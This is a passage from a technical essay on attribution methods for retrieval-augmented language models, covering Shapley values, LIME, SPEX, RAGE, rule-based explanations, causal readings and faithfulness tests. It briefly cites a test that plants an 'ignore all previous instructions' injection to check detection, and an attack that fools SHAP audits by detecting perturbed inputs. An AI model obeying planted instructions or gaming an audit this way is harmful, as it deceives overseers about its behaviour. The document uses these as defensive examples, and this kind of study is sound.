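In the ibuprofen example, the interaction between A and B is 0 when K is missing and 4 − 4 − 4 + 1 = −3 when K is present, so the index is −1.5. The negative sign shows that the two documents overlap. The interaction between K and A is 3 without B and 0 with B, so the index is 1.5. The positive sign shows that A's warning depends on the profile field, and the same is true of B's. But if K alone had a value of 4, all the interactions would be 0, so interaction scores can't be used to identify a supporting document when the model already knows the fact it contains.

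Ten documents form 45 pairs. If we have already run all 1,024 coalitions, we can compute the interactions without any more model runs. Otherwise, we can use fewer runs by measuring interactions only around the full prompt. We run the model on the full prompt, then with each document removed, then with each pair removed. This takes 56 runs and finds the −3 for documents A and B. It fails if three documents contain the warning, because removing any two of them changes nothing.

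The number of groups grows quickly. A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that existing interaction methods work for only about 20 features. Their method, SPEX, scales to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups of features have much effect. It writes the value function as a sum of one term for each group and looks for the few large terms. To find them without trying every group, it chooses which features to mask using an error-correcting code, which normally lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. An influential group then produces a pattern in the model's outputs that the algorithm can decode.

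In one example, Llama 3.2 3B answered a question from a text of 128 sentences, three of which annotators had marked as necessary. Out of more than 340,000 possible groups of three sentences, SPEX ranked exactly those three as the most important. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators had only listed the necessary sentences, not marked them as a combination. Agreement with the list shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but it's weaker evidence that the model combined them in the way SPEX describes. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

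SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features when groups can have up to five members, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). For ten documents, running the model on every coalition takes less computation than SPEX. The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It randomly masks parts of the input, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large groups with strong interactions usually contain smaller groups that also interact, and decision trees are good at finding such patterns.

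Butler and colleagues compared SPEX and ProxySPEX with the lasso, the linear method that ContextCite also uses. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on new altered prompts about 15% to 25% better than the lasso. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX identified influential features better than the lasso on only one of four datasets. An interaction method can do worse than a linear one if it doesn't have enough runs.

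Even 2,000 runs per answer is too many for routine use. The output also takes effort to read, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow. Another drawback is that both methods, like ContextCite, mask about half of the input at a time.

### Combinations and orderings

Sometimes the user only needs to know what would change the answer. RAGE, which Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAGE Against the Machine*, searches for the smallest group of documents whose removal changes the answer. It tries single documents first, then pairs, then groups of three. Within each size, it starts with the documents that received the most attention from the model or the highest scores from the retriever. It stops when the answer changes or it reaches a limit on the number of trials.

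In the ibuprofen example, RAGE would remove A, then B, then both. If the model stopped advising against ibuprofen only when both were removed, the tool would report that A and B together were necessary. This takes three runs and describes the redundancy more clearly than two scores of 0.5. Larger searches take more runs. With ten documents, trying every group of up to three takes 175. If the model can give the same answer without the documents, the search may try all 1,023 possible groups without finding a change.

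RAGE can also search in the other direction, starting with no documents and looking for the smallest group that produces a given answer. In one example, a user asked how many times Novak Djokovic had won an annual tennis award in the 2010s, and each of ten documents named one year's winner. The tool returned the five documents for the years he had won. These five make a useful citation because all of them are needed to reach the total.

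RAGE can also reorder the documents, which LIME and SHAP don't do. In another example, a user asked Llama 2 7B who was the best of three tennis players. The model chose Roger Federer, and the tool traced the answer to the first document, which ranked players by matches won. Moving that document to second place changed the answer to Djokovic, although the prompt contained the same information. A high Shapley value for the document would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown that the document's influence depended on its being first.

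Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders. RAGE tests the orders most similar to the original first, starting with the nine that swap two neighboring documents. This check takes little compute and can be added to any set of scores.

The tool's main weakness for written answers is that it detects changes by comparing the text, ignoring only capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. This works when the answer is a player's name. But it would treat "avoid it" and "you should not take it" as different answers, so it could report a group of documents that only affected the wording. For medical advice, we would need another model to judge whether the recommendation had changed.

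### If-then rules

Testing a single change can miss alternatives, because several groups of documents may each be enough to support the answer. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules that hold in every coalition, meaning every combination of the retrieved documents. A retention rule applies when certain documents are present, whatever else is in the prompt, and an omission rule applies when certain documents are absent.

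If K stays in the prompt and the model warns the user only when it has a warning to read, three rules describe the ibuprofen example:

- If A is present, the model advises against ibuprofen.
- If B is present, the model advises against ibuprofen.
- If A and B are both absent, the model doesn't advise against it.

A rule can show that documents affect an answer only in combination, which one score per document can't express. In a case study by Rorseth and colleagues, a medical chatbot wrongly played down a treatment whenever two particular documents were both present, but neither document was enough alone. Two moderate Shapley values wouldn't have made it clear that an engineer could fix the problem by removing either one.

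The search starts with all documents and removes more at each step. If the answer fails the condition for a coalition, none of that coalition's subsets can form a valid retention rule, so the algorithm skips them. The researchers tested this on 50 two-step questions with GPT-5 mini. With ten documents, finding all retention rules took about 500 runs, finding all omission rules took about 250, and finding both took about 750. Testing every coalition would take 1,024. They consider ten documents the practical limit. For larger collections, they suggest grouping documents, finding rules for the groups, and then splitting only the groups that matter. In a case study with 50 documents designed to attack a system, this grouping method took at most 78 runs to find two that worked only together.

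Retention rules test whether passages are sufficient, which can give very different results from omission rules, which test whether they are necessary. Trinh and colleagues measured both for their models before fine-tuning. With Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest improved accuracy as much on their own as all six did together. But removing those three reduced the improvement by only 44%, which suggests that the other three contained much of the same information.

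A rule must hold in every prompt it covers, so a single random answer can break it. With ten documents, a retention rule about one document covers 512 prompts. If each answer has a 1% chance of randomly breaking the rule, the chance that the rule holds in all 512 is about 0.6%. A more practical version would accept rules that hold in, for example, 95% of the prompts. Rorseth and colleagues leave this for future work.

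In-weight knowledge affects rules too. In the two-step questions, both relevant documents should have been necessary, and the researchers had told the model to answer "N/A" if the documents weren't sufficient. GPT-5 mini still sometimes gave the right answer without them. As a result, fewer omission rules held than expected, and more retention rules did. Some of those retention rules may name documents that contributed nothing, because the model would have given the right answer anyway.

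## Do the scores measure causal influence?

In the ibuprofen example, the profile field K ("takes lithium") has a Shapley value of 3. It is tempting to turn this number into a sentence such as "the system advised against ibuprofen because the user takes lithium". But that sentence can mean at least four things:

1. This edit changes this model's output. Deleting K from the prompt makes "avoid it" less likely.
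2. The feature matters on average. Over many altered prompts, adding K tends to make "avoid it" more likely.
3. The model relied on the feature internally. It used the text of K to work out the warning.
4. The fact brought about an outcome in the world. Something happened to this person because they take lithium.

| Claim | Leave-one-out effect | Exact Shapley value | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
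| This edit changes the output | yes, for the one edit tested | no | no |
| The feature matters on average | no | yes, with Shapley's weights | roughly, for prompts like those sampled |
| The model relied on it internally | only that the output depends on the text | only that the output depends on the text | weak evidence of the same |
| The fact caused an outcome in the world | no | no | no |

A leave-one-out effect compares two runs of the model, so it is direct evidence for the first claim. A Shapley value averages many such comparisons and supports the second. A nonzero Shapley value also proves that adding the feature changes the value of at least one coalition, because an average of zeros is zero, but that coalition may not be the one we care about. A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that the feature has no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

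LIME coefficients lack even this guarantee. Suppose two features raise the value by 1 only when both are present, and a third does nothing. When fitted on all eight coalitions with the default closeness weights and no penalty, LIME gives the first two about 0.77 each and the third about 0.008. The error is tiny here, but it shows that a small nonzero coefficient doesn't prove that a feature has any effect.

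### Why removing text is an intervention

We can delete "takes lithium" from a prompt and leave every other word alone, so any change in the model's probabilities must come from the deletion. In contrast, comparing people who take lithium with other people doesn't isolate the effect of lithium, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this argument for models in general. They separate the true features of a person from the inputs that someone feeds into the model. The true features may influence one another or share hidden causes. The inputs cause the output, and we can set them to whatever we like. If we set the inputs in S to the values x_S and leave the others to vary as they usually do, the expected output is

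$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where the inputs outside S keep their ordinary joint distribution, whatever x_S is. The only causal knowledge this requires is that inputs cause outputs.

Deleting text from a prompt is even simpler because it requires no averaging. Each of the eight values in the ibuprofen table is the result of an experiment on the model, and the difference between any two is the causal effect of changing one prompt into the other.

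Sarpong and Commey are stricter. They list "feature i caused the prediction" among the common misreadings of feature scores and say that a causal claim requires a separate causal model. That is right for claims about the world but too strict for claims about a prompt. An operator who reruns a prompt without one field doesn't need a causal graph of the user's life. (The operator does have to decide whether to rerun the search too, since that determines whether the result is a direct or a total effect.)

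### Correlated profile fields

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. This is a conditional expectation, which differs from the interventional one above whenever features are correlated.

Suppose the profile has a second field T, "has a blood test every three months", and the documents stay in every prompt. The model uses K but not T. The model's value is 4 for a user who takes lithium and 0 for anyone else. Half of all users take lithium, and exactly those users have the blood tests. The table gives the values for a user who takes lithium.

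| Fields we know | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 |
| K | 4 | 4 |
| T | 2 | 4 |
| K, T | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley value of K** | **2** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of T** | **0** | **1** |

The two columns differ only when we know T alone. The conditional calculation then uses the value for a lithium user, because anyone with the blood tests must take lithium. The interventional calculation leaves K at its usual mix of users. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to T, which the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues use the same kind of example to argue that conditional values are wrong for explaining a model. The dummy requirement doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the value function, which already includes the inference from T to K.

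The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the scores for a linear model with two standardized features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores the first feature, its conditional Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1,$$

where β₂ is the coefficient of the feature that the model does use. He also shows that, with two features, conditional values are the average of two incompatible causal stories. If lithium leads to blood tests, K should get all 2 units in the table. If blood tests lead to lithium, T should get them all. The average is 1 each. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation, which is a convincing objection to using it for the first two claims.

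*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes the view of Adler and others that a feature's influence should include what it reveals about other features. Conditional Shapley values include this information, so they can still help an auditor find proxies, as in redlining, where a neighborhood stands in for race. But they measure patterns among users as well as the model's behavior.

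Deleting text from a prompt avoids the choice between the two averages, since it compares the real prompt with one fixed alternative. Asking a language model to fill each gap with something plausible brings back the conditional average. If the blood tests (T) are still in the prompt, this rewriter may fill the gap with "takes lithium", and T's score then includes the effect of the text the rewriter added. But if the answering model itself infers from T that the user takes lithium, T did influence the answer and its score is correct.

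Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because interventional values require running the model on combinations of inputs it may never have seen, which they consider "inherently misleading". Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license, and swapping profile fields can easily produce such a user. Kumar and colleagues also cite an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the odd inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the scores look fair. A dishonest operator could do something similar by detecting a placeholder such as "[removed]".

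"Inherently misleading" seems too strong for prompts, since deleting a whole field or document usually leaves an ordinary one.

### Two systems with the same scores

Even when every value comes from a real intervention, we may not be able to predict the effect of another intervention from the scores. In the table below, the first system is the ibuprofen example. In the second, each feature adds its own amount.

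| Features in the prompt | Ibuprofen system | Additive system |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 3 |
| K, A | 4 | 3.5 |
| K, B | 4 | 3.5 |
| K, A, B | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley values of K, A, B** | **3, 0.5, 0.5** | **3, 0.5, 0.5** |
| **Loss from removing A** | **0** | **0.5** |
| **Loss from removing A and B** | **3** | **1** |

The two systems have the same scores, but removing both documents does three times as much harm in the ibuprofen system as in the additive one. Removing A alone does more harm in the additive system. An engineer therefore couldn't use the scores of 0.5 to predict whether the answer would survive an outage of the document collection.

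LIME happens to distinguish this pair, because its equal-weight coefficients for the ibuprofen system are 3.25, 0.75 and 0.75. But an additive system with contributions of 3.25, 0.75 and 0.75 has the same coefficients, and removing both documents from that system causes a loss of 1.5.

One extra model run with only K in the prompt distinguishes the two systems, because the value is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

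### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers every scoring method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

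The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values, and the baseline includes some values more than δ away from the current one. Second, the possible models include every model that matches either candidate answer near the input and is linear in two pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

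Now take any rule that picks one of the two answers by looking only at the scores. Its specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all models for which the first answer is true, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

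With a single feature, completeness means the score equals f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. We can change the model far from x to give that average any value we like, without changing the model's behavior near x. A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore have the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is recourse, which means working out whether a loan applicant should raise or lower a numerical feature to improve their chances of approval. The second is finding spurious features, which means testing whether the output changes at all when we slightly alter something like a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing on either task.

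This result describes the worst case, which may be rare, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing on nearly all of them. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

SHAP has both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, that no method can have a few reasonable properties at once, is slightly inaccurate.

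The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the task and then query the model directly. For spurious features, they draw n random values of the feature within the range and check whether the output ever changes. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, and it changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, this test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

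With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the change, and five queries together have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

### Features that are only present or absent

The theorem doesn't directly cover documents and profile fields that we either keep or delete. Its proof requires the feature to have other values, outside the range in question, where the model can behave differently. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would also work for discrete inputs with "more than a few distinct values", but these features have only two, present and absent. When there is only one such feature, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of removing it.

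With two or more features, we can get a similar result by changing the values of combinations. For any system that includes documents A and B, we can add an amount t to its value whenever exactly one of the two is in the prompt. In a random order, A is equally likely to come before or after B. Its contribution rises by t if it comes first and falls by t if it comes second, so its Shapley value doesn't change. The Shapley values of B and all other features don't change either. But the full prompt without A still contains B, so its value rises by t and A's leave-one-out effect falls by t.

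Since t can be any number, a complete list of Shapley values is compatible with any leave-one-out effect for A. A rule based only on the list cannot distinguish these systems, so its worst-case guarantee is again no better than guessing.

As an exception, a high enough Shapley value can guarantee that removing the feature lowers the value being explained. Suppose that value is the share of sampled answers that advise against ibuprofen, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding a feature to any coalition can then raise the share by at most 1. With n features, the leave-one-out effect has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value, so all the other terms together can contribute at most (n − 1)/n. If the Shapley value is above that limit, the leave-one-out effect must be positive, which means that removing the feature lowers the share. The limit is 2/3 for three features and 0.9 for ten, so few features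 will exceed it.

Real language models may well be closer to additive than these constructed systems, and only experiments can show how often the scores correctly predict the effect of an edit. Querying the model directly also works better here than for continuous features. There is no range of values to search, so checking one particular removal takes a single extra run if the value being explained is a log-probability.

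### What happens inside the model

The third claim is about how the model reached its answer. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the properties researchers want from feature scores. It requires that two models that give the same output for every input get the same scores. LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out all have this property when they work from exact input-output values, so they can't distinguish between different internal processes that produce the same outputs.

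One model might stop looking for warnings once it finds one in document A, while another reads documents A and B and compares them. If the two models give the same output for every prompt, they also get the same scores, even though only the second model used document B.

A nonzero leave-one-out effect shows that the model's computation depends on the deleted text, since otherwise the output couldn't change. But the computation may depend on the text's length or position rather than its meaning, just as blank lines changed the choices in Mohammadi's experiments. An effect of zero doesn't show that the model didn't use the text, as the duplicate warnings in A and B illustrate.

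We would have to examine or alter the model's internal states to test the third claim. Sarpong and Commey treat this as a separate field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a model computes rather than which inputs mattered.

### Facts about the user

Deleting "takes lithium" from a profile doesn't change what the user takes. If the user stopped taking lithium last year and never updated the profile, K has the same score of 3.

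Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study when an effect in a model does reveal a cause in the world. They switch a feature between absent and present, hold the other features fixed, and average the change in the predicted outcome over many people. Under four conditions, this average is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome:

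- The statistical relationships in the data match the real causal structure.
- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features exactly.
- No relevant variable is missing from the data.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

Their example of what can go wrong is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, although ice cream doesn't cause drownings. If the data also included what links the two, such as how many people went swimming, an exact model's prediction would no longer change with the sales figure.

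A causal reading is sometimes possible even when variables are missing. If an unobserved cause has an observed cause or effect of its own, that observed feature can serve as a proxy for it, though this can produce false positives. If it has neither, Cheng and colleagues say a causal reading is impossible.

The medical assistant doesn't meet these conditions if the outcome is lithium poisoning. The log-probability of the words "avoid it" isn't an estimate of this user's risk of poisoning, so the second condition fails. The profile probably also omits the user's dose and kidney function. K's score therefore can't show that lithium put this person in danger, which would require medical evidence.

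### Shapley values as a division of credit

Shapley values have a good defense as a rule for dividing credit, which doesn't depend on any of these claims. Business partners can agree on a rule for sharing profits without expecting it to predict what would happen if one of them left. Similarly, if we choose the features, the value function and the four requirements in advance, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 is the correct division by definition. Such a division is a reasonable basis for paying authors, for example.

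Whether the rule is a good one remains open to argument. Kumar and colleagues object to the additivity requirement, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". They give the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs with an average of zero. If the inputs are 2 and 6, the output is 12 and each gets a Shapley value of 6, even though one is three times as large. (That isn't obviously unfair, since knowing only one of the inputs leaves the expected output at zero.)

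Their other example, taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton, has nearly the same structure as the ibuprofen case. Some beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Suppose a beetle has both. People prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because the wings wouldn't have grown long without it but would have with only one of the mutations. The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6. These values rank the temperature first but don't show that it was necessary.

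Kumar and colleagues also show why a Shapley value is a poor guide to action. If a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², it is highest when x is 1. When x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across people, the average score is 0, so a person whose x is 1 scores 2 and their x gets a Shapley value of 2. They might take this large positive value as a reason to raise x further, which would lower their score.

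*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) offers a more ambitious defense. It proposes requirements based on financial knowledge and proves that Shapley values with a fixed reference text satisfy them. One requirement, monotonicity, is that a phrase must not get a negative score if substituting it for the reference phrase never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text is.

They illustrate this with FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94, and a neutral reference sentence scores about −0.04. "Strong" is assigned 0.95 of the difference, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These scores are sensible and would probably be useful to someone reviewing the model.

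But the proof doesn't give us much reason to prefer Shapley values. If adding a phrase never lowers the output, its Shapley value can't be negative, because it is an average of effects that are all zero or higher. Its leave-one-out effect can't be negative either. The condition is also hard to meet, since "strong" is good news before "earnings" but not before "decline". In Mohammadi's experiment, the word "only" raised the probability of the cheaper flight in some wordings and lowered it in others, so the requirement doesn't apply to its score.

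Chen and Guo argue that a method that behaves well in clear cases deserves more trust in messy ones, where the conditions may not hold. This is the weakest step in their argument. In the ibuprofen system, no feature ever lowers the value, so the monotonicity condition holds, but a reader still can't tell from the scores that removing both documents lowers the value by 3.

### What to report with the scores

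Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices that researchers leave unstated. Their taxonomy lists five such choices: the value function, the reference, the distribution of altered inputs, the path between reference and input, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Only the first three matter for LIME and SHAP on prompts. They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature scores, and the table applies this checklist to the ibuprofen example.

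| Item to report | In the ibuprofen example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | the model version, and the log-probability of "avoid it" |
| 2. Features and how scores are displayed | K, A and B, with signs |
| 3. Reference | the question and instructions alone |
| 4. Value function or distribution of altered inputs | deletion, with the documents held fixed |
| 5. Choice of coalitions | all eight |
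| 6. Requirements satisfied | efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | none, since the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | whether the scores change if the model's weights are randomized |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | a comparison of the scores with the effects of real edits |
| 10. Known weaknesses | A and B contain the same warning |

The first five items on the checklist would prevent many of the misunderstandings that come from comparing scores computed with different features or references. Outsiders can't do the eighth item for a closed model, because it requires access to the weights.

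However, the first eight entries could be identical for the ibuprofen system and the additive one, so only the ninth and tenth would reveal a difference. For the ninth, removing A alone would be enough, since that causes a drop of 0 in one system and 0.5 in the other. The checklist also has no item for the claim that the scores are meant to support. This omission matters because people then decide for themselves what the scores show. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for release.

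An eleventh item could fix this by stating the claim and the model run that tests it most directly. For the claim "the answer depends on the documents", that run uses the prompt with K alone.

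## How are the scores tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers test the scores by changing the prompt again and checking whether the model responds as the scores predict. The more accurate the predictions, the more faithful the scores. But researchers must choose which changes to make, and that choice often determines which method performs best.

### The main tests

The most common test removes the k highest-scoring features together and measures how far the log-probability of the recorded answer falls. A larger drop means the answer depended more on those features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this the top-k log-probability drop, while Sarpong and Commey use an older name, comprehensiveness. Sarpong and Commey also describe a companion test, sufficiency, which keeps only the top features and measures how far the prediction falls.

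Both tests use only the top of the list. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses all of it. We remove random subsets of the features, which leaves coalitions S₁ to S_m, and add up the scores φ of the features still present in each one. Then we compare these sums with the actual values:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{v(S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \phi_i\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr),$$

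where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists are in the same order. The table applies the tests to the ibuprofen example, using all eight coalitions for the LDS.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Equal-weight linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing the top feature | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drop after removing the top two | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value with only the top feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
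| LDS | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All three methods rank the profile field K first and tie documents A and B, so the removal and sufficiency tests can't distinguish between the methods. For k = 2, the removal test can barely distinguish the methods from chance, because removing two random features lowers the value by 3.67 on average. Leave-one-out has the highest LDS, even though its scores imply that removing both documents wouldn't lower the value, and removing them actually lowers it by 3.

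Similarly, a fit can be good overall but poor for the one edit an engineer has in mind. The linear fit has an R² of about 0.84, yet it gives each document a score of 0.75 even though removing either one alone changes nothing. R² is high because it covers all eight prompts, and most of the variation among them comes from K, which accounts for 76 of the 84 percentage points.

### Tests that match the method

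No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the removal test for k = 1, because leave-one-out scores each feature by the drop its removal causes, and the test measures that same drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling leave-one-out an oracle for k = 1. Similarly, their own method, ContextCite, fits its scores to random removals of about half the text, and the LDS tests those scores on more removals of that kind. The LDS therefore checks whether the fit carries over to new samples, but not whether it carries over to a prompt with one document missing.

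Trinh and colleagues point out both links, and their results largely follow the pattern. They tested four methods on three models and three datasets. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations, while AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in six. The gap between the two tests can be wide. For Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, AttriBoT's top-1 drop was 92.2 against ContextCite's 45.2, but its LDS was slightly lower, at 0.85 against 0.87. Someone who saw only the LDS would call the methods equally good. (In the other three combinations, ContextCite had the larger top-1 drop. Exact leave-one-out couldn't have lost there, so AttriBoT's shortcuts probably missed some important text.)

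Checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output between the full prompt and the reference prompt is even more circular. Sarpong and Commey note that a method passes trivially if it guarantees this total. Exact Shapley values would pass for any model, including one where they predicted the effect of every edit badly.

The rule for removing text can also determine which method scores best. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on a BERT model that classified film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over plausible replacements for it, and HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding tokens. The paper ran three versions of the test, each altering the text differently. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

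| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top words with plausible ones | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare methods, because the tests measure the similarity between two scoring methods rather than faithfulness. That conclusion is too strong for an operator who plans to delete documents, since a deletion test measures what the operator needs to know. But the argument is a good reason to distrust a general ranking of methods.

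### Comparing scores with chance

Removing a fifth of a text usually damages the output whichever words we remove, so a large drop in the answer's probability means little until we compare it with the drop from random removals. In one comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing the three segments each method scored highest lowered the average log-probability of Qwen2.5-7B's answers by 0.879 for SHAP and 0.802 for ContextCite. Removing three random segments lowered it by only 0.107, so both methods had clearly found text that mattered to the answers.

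In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top 20% of a text's tokens and measured how much of the model's prediction remained, then did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. They tested both deleting the other tokens and replacing them with tokens from other texts. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the top tokens did.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve 79% of the difference (0.22/0.28), which is better than 92% of random word sets. When unrelated words replace the deleted words, they preserve 39%, which is better than 68% of random sets.

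The gap can be much larger. When the task was to judge how two sentences relate logically, tokens chosen by Llama 3.2's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, replacement had the higher win rate, at 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. Across seven models and four tasks, 18 of the 56 combinations tested with deletion did worse than random tokens. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal rules and a random baseline, which is sound advice for LIME and SHAP too.

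Those 56 combinations used attention weights and gradients, so they don't show how often LIME or SHAP would do worse than chance on a language model. The paper did test LIME on BERT, where LIME had the best sufficiency of four methods on short film reviews (0.617). On long reviews it scored 0.182, while plain gradients scored 0.519, and none of LIME's 500 explanations was significantly better than random. That last result is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, because with 100 random sets per text and a correction across 500 texts, the test can't produce a rate between 0 and 10%.

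Testing a closed model also requires choosing how to judge the new text it writes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the top sentences, has the model write again, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text implies the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every method, because the model could fill the gap with knowledge stored in its weights. When cosine similarity replaced the judge, LIME and simple string matching did better, which the paper attributes to shared words. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the value function as well as the removal rule.

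### Tests with a known answer

We can avoid some of this circularity by building prompts where we already know which text matters. *TokenShapley* (2025) used 500 prompts of about 5,000 tokens in which the model had to look up a value stored under a key, and only one entry contained the answer. With 64 altered prompts, ContextCite found that entry every time on both Llama 3 and Mistral. With eight, it found the entry 82.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 80.8% on Mistral. Comparing embeddings, without running the model on altered prompts, found it only 57.8% of the time.

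Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in the text given to a model, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is useful because a person reading a long retrieved page could easily miss one malicious sentence.

These cases are the easiest because the decisive text has no duplicate, the model can't have learned its content in training, and the text is relevant without a profile field. High accuracy here shows that a method works and that its sample is large enough, but all three conditions fail in the ibuprofen example.

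In other tests, researchers reword a prompt slightly and check whether the scores stay similar. Ju and colleagues cite an attack by Sinha and others that lowered the rank correlation of scores by more than 20% while changing fewer than a tenth of the words on average. Ju and colleagues object that the model may have processed the new wording differently, in which case the scores should change. Mohammadi's experiments support this objection, because the measured effect of the word "only" on the model changed with the surrounding wording.

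### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness with two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of each change in a specified set to within a tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi,$$

where Δ is the measured change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply. Validity means that the altered inputs are ones the model was trained to handle.

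A rank correlation can be high even when the predicted losses are far from the real ones, but agreement takes the sizes of the losses into account. The table compares real and predicted losses for every removal from the full ibuprofen prompt.

| Removed | Actual loss | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
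| K and one document | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.75 |

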